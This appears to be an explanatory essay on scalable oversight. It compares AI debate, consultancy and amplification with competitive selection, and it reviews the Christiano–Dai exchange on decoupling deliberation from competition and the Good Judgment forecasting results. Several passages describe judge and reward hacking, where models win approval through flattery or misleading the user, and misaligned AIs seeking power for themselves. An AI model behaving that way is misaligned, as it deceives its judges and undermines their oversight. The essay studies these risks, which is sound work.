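# Whether competition or deliberation better finds the truth when human time is scarce

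## The question and what is scarce

People often have to accept or reject work that they could not have done themselves, as when a patient weighs a surgeon's advice or an investor weighs an engineer's report. AI models have made this far more common, because they produce long technical answers in seconds on subjects where most of their users are not experts. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One broad strategy is to make reasoners compete, so that bad reasoning is exposed or loses influence. The other is to build reasoners that aim at the truth and let them deliberate, which here means thinking, gathering evidence and talking with others to reach a correct or considered view.

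Suppose a manager at a small company asks an AI model whether a new version of the firm's payment software could ever charge a customer twice. The model answers no and supplies thirty pages of analysis. The only mistake is on page 19, where the model assumes that two requests from the same customer never arrive at the same moment. The manager has ten minutes before the release goes out, and she reads code slowly. If she needs two minutes to read a page properly, she can read five pages. If she picks them at random, she has a one in six chance of reading page 19.

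She could instead give the thirty pages to a rival model and ask it for the worst error it can find. Its reply cites page 19 and describes two requests a few milliseconds apart, so she can spend all ten minutes on that page. This works if the rival can find the mistake and she can tell a real objection from an invented one. The second condition matters because a model told to attack will usually produce some objection, even to a fully correct analysis.

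Or she could use a model whose developers trained it to reason carefully and report its doubts, and mostly take its word. She would spend her ten minutes on its conclusion and the doubts it lists. Most of the checking would have happened earlier, on other questions, and she would be trusting that what the model learned there carries over to payment software. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that work on scalable oversight has mostly studied how to certify that a given answer is correct and has neglected how to make sure that a model learns to answer correctly.

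The manager is the judge, the person (or weaker model) that decides which answer to accept. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI models argue against each other and the judge picks the winner. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it, often after asking questions. The manager would be running a consultancy if she spent her ten minutes questioning the original model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that people using a chatbot are ordinarily in this position.

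Some versions of consultancy are harder for the judge than others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assign the consultant a side, so in half the sessions it argues for something false. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the model defend whatever answer it produced, because forcing it to defend one it would not endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is.

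### Selection and exposure

Competition is any arrangement in which one deliberator (a person, group or AI model) gains reward, influence or resources when another loses them. It does two separate jobs, and people arguing for or against it often switch between the two.

People who deliberate poorly make damaging mistakes and lose influence as a result, so over time the views that remain influential are better on average. This selection effect is called competitive discipline. How much of it people need is the central question in Paul Christiano's essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* and the exchange beneath it. He summarizes the rosy view as one in which a few people go wrong and "competition weeds them out".

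Prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, give the clearest formal picture. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2012) assumes that every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. The market's forecast is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, and it changes after each event exactly as Bayes' law would update it. Suppose two traders have $100 each, and one gives an event a probability of 80% while the other gives it 40%. The market price is 60%. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p$, the trader's own probability divided by the market's, so the first trader now has about $133 and the second about $67. If they disagree in the same way about the next event, the price will be 67%. The second trader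 now has less influence on the price, although nobody has explained to him where he went wrong and he may not have changed his mind.

He may also have been the better forecaster and unlucky. One event is little evidence of skill, so selection needs a long run of questions whose answers eventually become known, and participants who stay around. The market selection hypothesis in economics is the claim that people with inaccurate beliefs go broke in the long run. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a model in which the hypothesis fails because people with more accurate beliefs die before those beliefs have made them rich, and prices follow the opinions of people who were right in the past.

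Exposure works within a single question. A rival points to page 19, and the judge looks at it. This requires no track record or known outcome, but the rival must be able to find the flaw and the judge must be able to follow the objection. It doesn't require a contest, since a helpful colleague could also point to page 19. Competition adds a motive to look hard, but also a motive to make something up. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' protocol is somewhere between a rival and a helpful colleague, because it is free to agree with the answer it reviews.

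Selection can help the manager only if she chose this model because others had a worse record on payment code. During the ten minutes, only exposure can help her. So evidence that markets gradually reduce the influence of bad forecasters is weak evidence that a rival model will catch an error in one document. A rival that is good at catching errors may also do nothing to improve deliberators in general.

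### Imitation and reward

"Training a model to track the truth" can also mean two things. One is imitation, in which developers collect examples of careful human reasoning and train the model to predict what the person would do next. The model learns the person's habits, such as stating an assumption and then testing it, along with the person's errors. Imitation also needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, and nobody at the manager's firm can demonstrate a flawless thirty-page analysis.

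Amplification is meant to get past that limit by combining many short steps of human or model reasoning into an answer better than any single step could give. In the version described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the model then learns to predict the combined result.

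The alternative is to train the model with a reward, a number that scores what it produced. Training then makes outputs like those that scored well more likely. The simplest kind, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an outcome reward, is 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Since nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, it can in principle learn methods that no person would have demonstrated.

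Ignoring the method is also the weakness of outcome rewards. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes, a model can reach a correct answer by luck despite flawed logic and still receive the full reward. Developers can score every step of the reasoning instead, but according to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), this requires a human expert to evaluate each step of each attempt or a formal verifier to check each inference.

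All this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. When nobody does, the number has to come from a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training pushes the model towards whatever the judge approves of. Judge hacking is learning to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that judges tend to overrate. If the manager's approval were the reward, and she trusted analyses with many code excerpts, training would produce models that quote a great deal of code, even if they had no plan to deceive her.

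Selection and exposure also occur together when debaters are rewarded. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, one model proposes a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong. If the proposer's reward $r$ is the share of the judge's votes it wins, the critic receives $1-r$. Within a single debate, the critic's job is to expose errors in the solution. Over thousands of debates, the rewards also select among styles of argument by making the losing ones rarer. This selection changes a model's habits, whereas selection in a market changes traders' wealth. If the judge consistently misses a certain kind of error, the rewards will favor arguments that contain it.

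### Four kinds of scarcity

"Human time is scarce" combines several shortages that call for different remedies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a shortage of time from a shortage of expertise, noting that supervision breaks down if an AI system acts faster than a person can review its work or operates outside the reviewer's expertise. Questions with checked answers and computing power are also scarce.

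Minutes of attention are the easiest scarce resource to count. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) treat human time as typically one of the most expensive resources in oversight, and measure a protocol by how little of the transcript the judge has to inspect. Besides saving time, using fewer checks can prevent mistaken rejections. Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer who carries out a series of small checks and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. Each extra check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance for a tired reviewer to reject a true one. If the manager performs each check correctly 95% of the time, and the model answers all her questions adequately, a sound analysis has about a 77% chance of passing five checks and about a 46% chance of passing fifteen. The second figure would be lower if it took into account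 that fifteen checks leave her less effort for each.

Human attention is also scarce during training, when a model may need verdicts on far more answers than people can read. Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates.

More time does not always make up for a judge's lack of expertise. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge faced with a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics she has never seen. Telling her which lemma is wrong does not help, because she does not know what the words in it mean, so the debaters have to continue until they disagree about a step simple enough for her to check. There are also different kinds of expertise. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving asks in what way the debaters know more than the judge, which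 could be knowledge of a text, skill at reasoning, or knowing how to wire a house. The judge may have one advantage, since Zhang and colleagues cite work by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber for the claim that people tend to be better at evaluating arguments put to them than at scrutinising their own.

Checked answers are those whose correctness is known independently of any judge, such as a solved equation or a forecast about an event that has since happened. Games, mathematics and much of programming provide many of them. Elasky and colleagues contrast these with "fuzzier" work such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, and Kenton and colleagues add summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Some answers arrive too late to learn much from. Christiano and colleagues give the example of economic policy, which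 one might judge by several years of growth. The manager's question is only half checkable, because a test can show that two simultaneous requests cause a double charge, but no finite number of passed tests can show that a double charge will never happen.

Computing power is the scarce resource that money can buy fastest. A rival's attack requires at least one more run of a model, and amplification runs several copies for each question. But a firm can rent more computers in an afternoon, while a new expert takes years to train, so most oversight protocols use more computation to reduce the time or skill the judge needs.

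The strategies use these four in different proportions. Exposure uses computation and some of the judge's attention for every decision. Imitation takes expert time in advance, and reward for checked answers takes a large stock of suitable questions. Selection also needs checked answers and has to wait for them.

### Using both at once

The manager can combine the two strategies. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, debaters also deliberate, since each model reasons in private before it writes the text that the judge and its opponent see. A firm can also select among deliberators by keeping the forecaster or model with the best record on questions that have since been settled. Irving and colleagues also describe ways to combine debate with amplification.

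Combining competition and deliberation might depend on calibration, the match between how confident a deliberator is and how often it is right. Researchers can measure this by asking for a confidence rating with each answer, as Carro and colleagues do when their judges rate their confidence from 0 to 100. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A manager who receives twenty analyses a week from such a model could accept the ones it is nearly sure of and have a rival challenge the rest, so that she spends her limited time where errors are most likely. But if the developers later trained the model to win debates, and judges favoured speakers who sound certain, the training could weaken the calibration that this arrangement depends on.

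## Christiano and Wei Dai on whether competition keeps deliberators honest

Paul Christiano, who helped devise both debate and amplification, wrote an essay in 2021 on how to keep competition out of people's thinking. In it he asks how humanity should work out what it wants, a much larger question than how to use one manager's ten minutes. He counts war, politics, advertising and business as competition. He would like to separate deliberation from all of them, but he worries about how people would think if nothing punished their mistakes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about related problems for years on the forum LessWrong, took that worry much further in the comments. Neither had much data, so their conclusions depend a good deal on which of their assumptions are plausible.

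### Letting AI systems do the competing

Christiano objects that competition changes the people who take part. They have to become good at winning fights, rely on whatever kind of AI is available first, and adopt ideologies because those ideologies spread well. He expects the pressure to grow as AI systems begin to compete on people's behalf. People who could deliberate in peace would delegate to an AI only when they trusted its judgment more than their own, and would hold views because they really believed them.

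One remedy is for Alice and Bob, the rivals in Christiano's examples, to pause their competition until they have settled what they want. But they would have to stop building as well as fighting, since almost any economic development could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano doesn't dismiss the idea of a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people need another approach in the meantime.

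Christiano's alternative is decoupling, in which Alice and Bob keep competing but prevent the contest from affecting how they think. It depends on intent-aligned AI, meaning AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Alice and Bob each entrust their money and safety to such a system. The two AIs trade, build and if necessary fight, each trying to gain influence that its owner can later use for any purpose. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob read, talk and think. Once Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her AI how to use what it has gained. People can already do a little of this without AI by competing now and planning to reflect later, but thirty years of fighting would change who Alice and Bob are before they began to reflect. With capable AIs, their own efforts would eventually add so little to the contest that they could stop thinking about it.

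If the AIs are misaligned, the plan fails. Alice's best way to compete might then be to empower a system that seeks power for itself, and in the long run she would be competing with it too. Society would end up pursuing whatever goals capable AIs tend to have. One commenter pointed out that as the contest becomes stranger and more complicated, even an aligned AI may be unable to infer what its owner would want. It would have to ask her, so she would again have to think about the contest.

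### Alice, Bob and Charlie

Christiano himself raises the most serious objection, which is that in a perfect decoupling, the resources people end up with don't depend at all on how well they deliberate. He gives three examples of people who would normally lose influence. He reuses the name Alice for someone who doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it, and who would lose ground to people who care more about future influence. Bob belongs to a community with terrible epistemic norms, the habits and rules by which a group decides what to believe. The community keeps making factual errors and reaches insane conclusions about how to use what it owns, so communities with more accurate views would overtake it. Charlie is careless, and given long enough will build a misaligned AI or go mad, but would normally lose influence gradually to more effective people.

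As a made-up example, suppose Bob's community and its neighbour start out equally rich, but the community's mistakes hold its growth to 1% a year while its neighbour's wealth grows by 3%. After a century the neighbour is about seven times as rich, and Bob's community has gone from half of the total wealth to an eighth. If they decouple, Bob's AI does the investing. It doesn't share the community's beliefs, so it invests as well as the neighbour's AI, and the community still has its half when the time comes to spend it.

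The three cases don't support competition equally well. Bob's factual errors can lose him money, but his community's conclusions about what wealth is for may not, since people can invest well and then spend the proceeds on something worthless. Alice loses influence because she isn't interested in it, and those who want it most replace her, which is not obviously an improvement. Charlie's case probably supports competition best, although a slow loss of influence protects nobody if the accident comes early and harms everyone.

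Christiano still favors decoupling on balance, though he says he has no settled view. He calls competition an important "sanity-check" on deliberation, but not a robust or optimal safeguard.

### Dai's argument from drift

In his first comment, Dai asks whether deliberation has got as far as it has only because of competition. He argues that today's epistemic norms came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. He suggests that very few people may know how to deliberate well without that pressure, and that societies that no longer feel it may slide back.

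Christiano replied that this pessimistic view differed only in degree from the optimistic one, in which a few people go wrong. In the pessimistic view, almost everyone does, and there would be no progress without competition. He added an even more pessimistic version, in which every group eventually fails, so humanity has to keep splitting into new groups and selecting among them.

Dai offers two explanations of how norms could decay even though nobody wants them to. One is that people use beliefs, including beliefs about how to weigh evidence, to signal things about themselves, much as they use clothes. A group might come to admire people who distrust official statistics, or people who never change their minds, for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norm is any good. Dai suggests that certain groups happened upon unusually effective norms by chance, and that competition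 then spread their influence. This resembles evolution by mutation and selection. If selection stops, mutations continue, and since there are presumably far more bad sets of norms than good ones, most later changes will be for the worse.

Dai's other explanation is technology, which can disrupt a society's norms unintentionally. He thinks cable news and social media have recently done this. Christiano imagines people keeping new technology out of their deliberation until they are ready for it. Dai accepts that this might eventually stop such drift, but he doubts that many people would choose to live that way and thinks they might never recover what they have already lost.

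The historical argument is weaker than it first appears. The societies that spread Enlightenment norms also had better ships and guns, so their conquests don't show that the norms deserved to spread. Dai's argument works only if the norms helped produce the ships and guns, which they may have done. Even then, competition explains how the norms spread but not how anyone came up with them, which Dai attributes to chance. A society that copies a richer rival's methods is also deliberating, because it is drawing a conclusion from evidence, even if competition prompted it to do so.

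Christiano's main reply was that he saw little empirical evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He considered whether backsliding might be worse in the world he has in mind, where everyone has secure property and a high quality of life. Perhaps communist China changed course only because it was failing to solve basic practical problems, and a comfortable society would never get such a warning. But he didn't see much evidence for this either, and he observed that violence and insecure property, both of which decoupling would remove, play an essential role in many of the scenarios with a lot of backsliding.

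Dai answered that nobody can have direct evidence of *permanent* backsliding, because nobody can see into the far future. But he saw severe backsliding in the present. In local policy discussions, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him were certain that "the election was stolen" from Donald Trump, and he could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had once trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to be vaccinated against COVID.

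These are a few anecdotes from one person's surroundings. They also come from a country with plenty of economic and political competition, so if they show decay, they also show that the existing kind of competition does not prevent it. Dai's claim was about competitive pressure "of a certain kind", so he could say that this was the wrong kind. But he would then need to say which kind works, and whether decoupling would remove it.

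### What the two guesses imply

Dai also asked how much of the future's potential value people will lose by failing to deliberate correctly. He included cases where people never recover from a bad idea, and cases where others persuade them of one and they then have their AIs make it permanent. He guessed "easily >50%".

Christiano guessed that people would lose 10% to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy failures but would leave most of the hard ones untouched, which would reduce the total loss from about 20% to about 15%.

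On his guesses, competition is worth those five points before subtracting the harm it does. If the total loss from competition distorting people's values is $c$ points, decoupling is better whenever $c$ is greater than 5. Christiano gives no figure for $c$, but someone who shares his fear that competition may lead humanity somewhere it doesn't want to go could easily put it above 5.

Dai's figure is harder to use in this way because he doesn't say how much of the loss competition would prevent. If competition prevented half, it would save at least 25 points, and decoupling would look dangerous. But his total includes people who fall for persuasion, and competition gives others a motive to persuade them. Someone could therefore accept that people will waste more than half of the future's value through bad thinking and still conclude that competition increases the loss.

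Christiano and Dai disagree less than the percentages suggest. Christiano thought the value lost to bad deliberation was about as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received 10 to 100 times less investment, though he was more optimistic than Dai and would give it lower priority. He thought the easy failures came mainly from the ability to lock in a poor view, so he would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Competition doesn't obviously help with this, because a person who has locked in a belief may lose influence as a result but cannot learn from the loss.

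Dai asked what made Christiano so sure that nearly everyone would eventually "snap out of" their bad ideas. Christiano's essay contains part of an answer. The kind of moral change he trusts involves many people talking, gradually refining their norms and raising new generations. But people have corrected themselves this way under competition, so their history can't settle whether they would do so without competition.

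Neither guess comes from a calculation. In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai mentions the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate that the future, if humanity survives, will have 5–10% of the value it might have had. Dai says he is similarly pessimistic but is now reluctant to offer a number. The baseline for measuring the losses is also unclear. Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) lists being bad at philosophy among humanity's main flaws. The philosopher Toby Ord was sympathetic but replied that he wasn't sure how to turn that into a meaningful statement.

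### When winning requires being right

Competition selects for winning, so it favors accurate beliefs only where inaccurate ones make people lose. Both arguments depend on how often that happens.

Dai searched for the source of the comparison with clothes and found an article by the economist Robin Hanson, probably *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?* (1997), a short essay that Hanson lists under "Half-Baked Ideas" in his work in progress. Clothes keep people warm and show others who they are, and the showing matters more in milder weather. Beliefs likewise guide people's actions and signal their loyalty, education or independence. Hanson expects accuracy to dominate where mistakes bring strong personal penalties and others take little interest in what one believes, as with engineering projects and military missions. He expects signalling to dominate where social interest is high and the personal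 penalty is small, as with large elections and abstract questions of philosophy, religion and science. People find it hard to keep an accurate belief in private while displaying a more fashionable one.

Hanson's view, if right, supports Dai, because decoupling makes false beliefs less harmful to the people who hold them. Alice's AI handles her investments and her defence, so false beliefs about either no longer harm her, and she can choose those beliefs for what they signal to others. People's beliefs could then drift from the truth even on subjects where they are now fairly accurate.

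But Christiano mostly wants people to deliberate about questions of value, such as what they want and how to settle their disagreements. Hanson puts abstract philosophy among the subjects on which mistakes already do the individual very little harm. If competition has never done much to correct people's philosophy, they lose little correction by leaving competition. Most of Dai's examples of backsliding are similar, since one voter's false belief about an election does that voter almost no harm. The vaccine example fits less well, because people's beliefs about vaccines can affect their own health.

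Dai could reply that epistemic norms are general habits. A community that learns from bankruptcies and collapsed bridges to respect evidence may carry the habit over to moral questions, and later generations may lose it if AIs build all the bridges. The dispute then depends on whether good habits carry over from questions where mistakes are penalized to questions where they aren't. Neither Christiano nor Dai has evidence on this, although research on selecting and training human forecasters shows what people can learn when somebody scores their answers.

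Hanson also thinks people can benefit from delegating decisions to institutions such as political parties and academic journals, where social pressure may be better aligned with accuracy. An aligned AI could be an extreme case. It would need accurate beliefs about the world to compete, whatever its owner believed, so Bob's community could remain wrong about nearly everything without becoming poorer. The AI would then protect Bob from the consequences of his errors without correcting them, which was Christiano's original worry.

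### Persuasion is both at once

Decoupling assumes that people can tell deliberation from competition, but they often can't when someone is trying to persuade them. Alice needs to talk to Bob because he knows things she doesn't, may think in ways she wouldn't, and can give her the best arguments for his views. But if she will one day control a great deal of wealth, Bob has a motive to influence how she decides to use it. He can leave out inconvenient facts or play on her fears while seeming to discuss the question honestly.

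The motive also brings back the race that decoupling was meant to end. If a smarter Bob can manipulate Alice, each wants to become smarter first and may rely on an AI they wouldn't otherwise trust. One commenter worried that Alice couldn't tell whether Bob, or his AI, was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trust each other could still deliberate, but they couldn't share their insights with anyone else. Christiano agreed that the line between deliberation and competition isn't crisp for groups.

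Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time before meeting again. But neither could then draw on the other's knowledge, and either might come back hostile. They could agree not to manipulate each other, but somebody would have to define manipulation and enforce the agreement. Dai thought that in a sane civilization a great many people would already be studying how to do this, and that almost nobody was. Christiano admits that he has no clean answer and doesn't expect that deliberation can be completely decoupled from competition.

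Persuasion is a problem for Dai's side as well. When people compete by persuading, those with convincing arguments win, whether or not the arguments are true. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017), the political scientist Ian Shapiro defends competition between parties that offer voters rival programs. He argues that institutions meant to encourage deliberation undermine it, and that people with intense preferences and plenty of resources can easily take them over and bargain for what they want. So removing open competition may only move it into the discussion, where it is harder to see.

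AI could make the problem worse. Dai argues that developers train AI models best where feedback is fast and easy to get, which isn't the case in philosophy or long-term strategy. Models may therefore learn to produce convincing philosophical arguments sooner than correct ones. But he has also noted that philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results, so AI might speed up philosophy more than science. Even with honest AIs, he points out, people who have read the same arguments often reach very different conclusions, and there may soon be far more arguments than anyone has time to read.

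### Keeping some of the competition

Christiano hopes to keep some of the benefits of competitive discipline with less of the harm. One possibility is to let people compete only in "safe" domains. He would much rather see states compete to be good places to live than fight wars. Residents of a badly run state feel the effects, and if they can move away, its government has a reason to find out what went wrong. This should work for housing or medicine, but it would do less to correct beliefs about the distant future, which a state can get wrong without becoming an unpleasant place to live.

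Competition for status might work on some of those questions. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai describes LessWrong as a community where people gain status by pointing out where others have not been careful or skeptical enough. Its members are still signalling, but they want to signal that they reason well. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly credits much of humanity's moral progress to large networks of people with different blind spots, who can point out each other's errors. This process exposes errors instead of selecting against the people who make them, so nobody needs to lose money. It does need enough independent critics, and the same commenter worries that a few AI models that all think alike could come to dominate the network.

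Christiano also mentions temporary paternalistic restrictions, which society would relax once people had shown a reasonably high level of competence. These could stop Charlie from doing anything irreversible and Bob's community from locking in its views. But somebody would have to decide what counts as competence and who has it, and if Dai is right that hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competition, it's unclear who is qualified.

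Careful deliberators could also test themselves early on by looking for choices that would make them lose out in open competition, then thinking hard about whether they endorse those choices anyway. Suppose a community limits working hours and discovers that it would fall behind a neighbour that doesn't. It may have made a mistake, or it may just value something other than growth. It would lose out in open competition either way, but the test lets its members consider which is true. People like Alice would never run the test, though, and Christiano fears that most people are not careful enough to stay honest without some outside pressure.

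### How much time each of them assumes

The essay describes people who change slowly and go on living recognizable lives, even though technology would allow something much stranger. In the comments, Christiano said he had been imagining ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps as much as a generation, but added that this "might just not be realistic". His best single guess, which he did not consider very likely, was that people would quickly agree to protect those who wanted to go slowly, and that some of them would then take years or decades over their decisions.

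Thinking slowly has a drawback if the contest continues at full speed. Alice and Bob would both like to promise to treat each other well while neither knows who will end up with the power. If the contest ends during the years they spend agreeing on terms, the winner no longer has the same reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests a minimal early agreement, for example that both will avoid learning who won until they have reached a better one. So his plan takes years of people's time and may also require them to make a few important decisions in a hurry.

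Dai now wants a pause in AI development, not more competition. But in *The Long (Self-)Correction* he argues that humans are too flawed to deliberate their way to safety just by having more time. He hopes that humans, who have "mysteriously" made progress over very long periods, might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop them. This fits awkwardly with his 2021 argument, because if competition caused that progress, a long and peaceful pause might remove the competition.

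Hanson, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), objects to any plan for halting irreversible change for centuries while people work out what is valuable. He argues that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, so preventing them would require something like a world government. People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal, and if a small group could veto ending it, it might never end. His objection applies more to pausing than to decoupling, since decoupling lets the economy keep changing.

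Selection also takes time. In the example of Bob's community, a century of slower growth cut its share from a half to an eighth, but after ten years it would still have about 45%. If Christiano's decade is all the time people have, competition at ordinary growth rates would barely reduce the influence of those who think badly. Much faster growth could change this. If Bob's community grew at 10% a year and its neighbour at 30%, the neighbour would be five times as rich within the decade, though by then AIs would probably be making most of the decisions that produced the difference.

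## Selecting or training human forecasters, and what discussion costs

Christiano and Dai disagreed about how well people would think if their mistakes had no consequences for them. A forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 shows part of how people think when someone scores their predictions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsors research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete to predict political and economic events around the world. The Good Judgment Project, a group that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned most of them to different ways of working, so its results bear directly on whether to train forecasters, let them talk to each other, or keep only the best.

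The volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before they could start, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. For each question, they gave a probability and could revise it until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

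Each forecaster received a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities given and what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$B = (q-o)^2 + \big((1-q)-(1-o)\big)^2 = 2(q-o)^2,$$

where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and $o$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Somebody who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while somebody who always says 50% scores 0.5. The rule gives people a reason to report their doubts. A forecaster who really thinks that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 if she says 70%, but 0.60 if she says 100%.

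### Training, teams and elite teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the tournament. Some volunteers worked alone and others in teams that discussed the questions on a website. Within each group, some took a training module of about 45 minutes. At the end of the first year the researchers picked the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

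| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone reduced error by about 8% and teamwork alone by about 18%. The superforecasters' error was half that of untrained people working alone and about a third lower than trained teams'.

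The training taught people to begin with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome had occurred. It also taught them to average several estimates and warned them about overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed its effects through all four years. The module changed from year to year but never took more than an hour. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These figures leave out people who attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year, so they describe fairly committed volunteers. In the fourth year, trained and untrained forecasters both reported spending about four hours a week on the work, so extra time does not explain the trained group's higher accuracy.

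Scoring alone helped much less. Forecasters could see their scores and rank, but volunteers with a year's experience were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both had an average score of 0.39. People who revised their forecasts tended to be more accurate, though this may partly reflect the kind of people who choose to revise. These results give little support to the idea that feedback alone will make careless deliberators careful.

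The training results are more encouraging for Christiano, because they show that a few general habits, learned in less than an hour, can help for many months on subjects from missile tests to elections. But they don't settle his dispute with Dai. The forecasters knew somebody would score every answer, so the tournament can't show whether they would keep the habits on questions nobody would score.

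Talking made teams more accurate. In the first year, the researchers also had a group work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts. Among untrained volunteers in the middle weeks, this group averaged 0.39, barely better than the 0.40 of people who saw no one else's forecasts, while teams averaged 0.33. Team members shared news articles and criticized each other's reasons, and those who commented more were somewhat more accurate. Some of the gain may have come from extra lessons the teams received in explaining forecasts and offering constructive criticism. The incentives were also unusually favorable to honest discussion, because the project paid people for taking part regardless of accuracy and gave each team its own score, so a member lost nothing by helping a teammate.

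The reasons the superforecasters did so well are less clear. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been mostly luck. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which analyzes more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, likewise found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. People with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to forecast better. But the project also gave the superforecasters a flattering title and equally able teammates, and it left no comparable group of top performers working alone. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

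Superforecasters also worked much harder. In the second year, they answered an average of 95 questions each and made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of regular teams answered 61 questions and made 1.6 predictions per question. Multiplying those averages gives roughly 740 predictions a year for a superforecaster and 100 for a regular team member. An organization that hires superforecasters gets better judgment per person but also much more of each person's time, and the tournament doesn't show how accurate they would be with only the manager's ten minutes.

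### How many checked answers selection needs

Selection works only if past scores reflect skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one forecaster is right 60% of the time and another 75% of the time. An employer gives both the same yes-or-no questions, keeps whoever gets more right, and tosses a coin if they tie. After checking 10 answers from each, the employer picks the better forecaster about 76% of the time, and after 40, about 92%.

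Picking a few good forecasters out of a crowd is harder. If 95 forecasters are right 60% of the time and 5 are right 75% of the time, then on average 4.4 of the weaker forecasters and 1.2 of the stronger ones will get at least nine out of 10 questions right. Nearly four-fifths of these high scorers will be weaker forecasters who got lucky. The employer can raise the threshold or ask more questions, but each extra question uses up another checked answer.

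Probabilities carry more information than right-or-wrong answers, but a single surprise can still make good forecasters look bad. One question in the first year was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, even though training and teamwork were the better method overall.

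The Good Judgment Project had enough questions to average out such surprises. It had 85 closed questions in the first year and 114 in the second, and its volunteers answered an average of 48 and 65 of them, respectively. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) write that the search for elite forecasters involves thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years. They warn that a study with fewer questions may identify the top performers less reliably, and one with fewer people may have to lower its standard for elite forecasters.

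An organization needs fewer checked answers to train forecasters than to select them. Once an experiment has shown that a training module works, the organization can give it to a new employee who has no track record. Someone recruiting judges for debates between AI models could both select and train them, but only selection would require past debates with known correct outcomes. A judge's good record on one subject also might not carry over to another.

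### Markets against pooled forecasts

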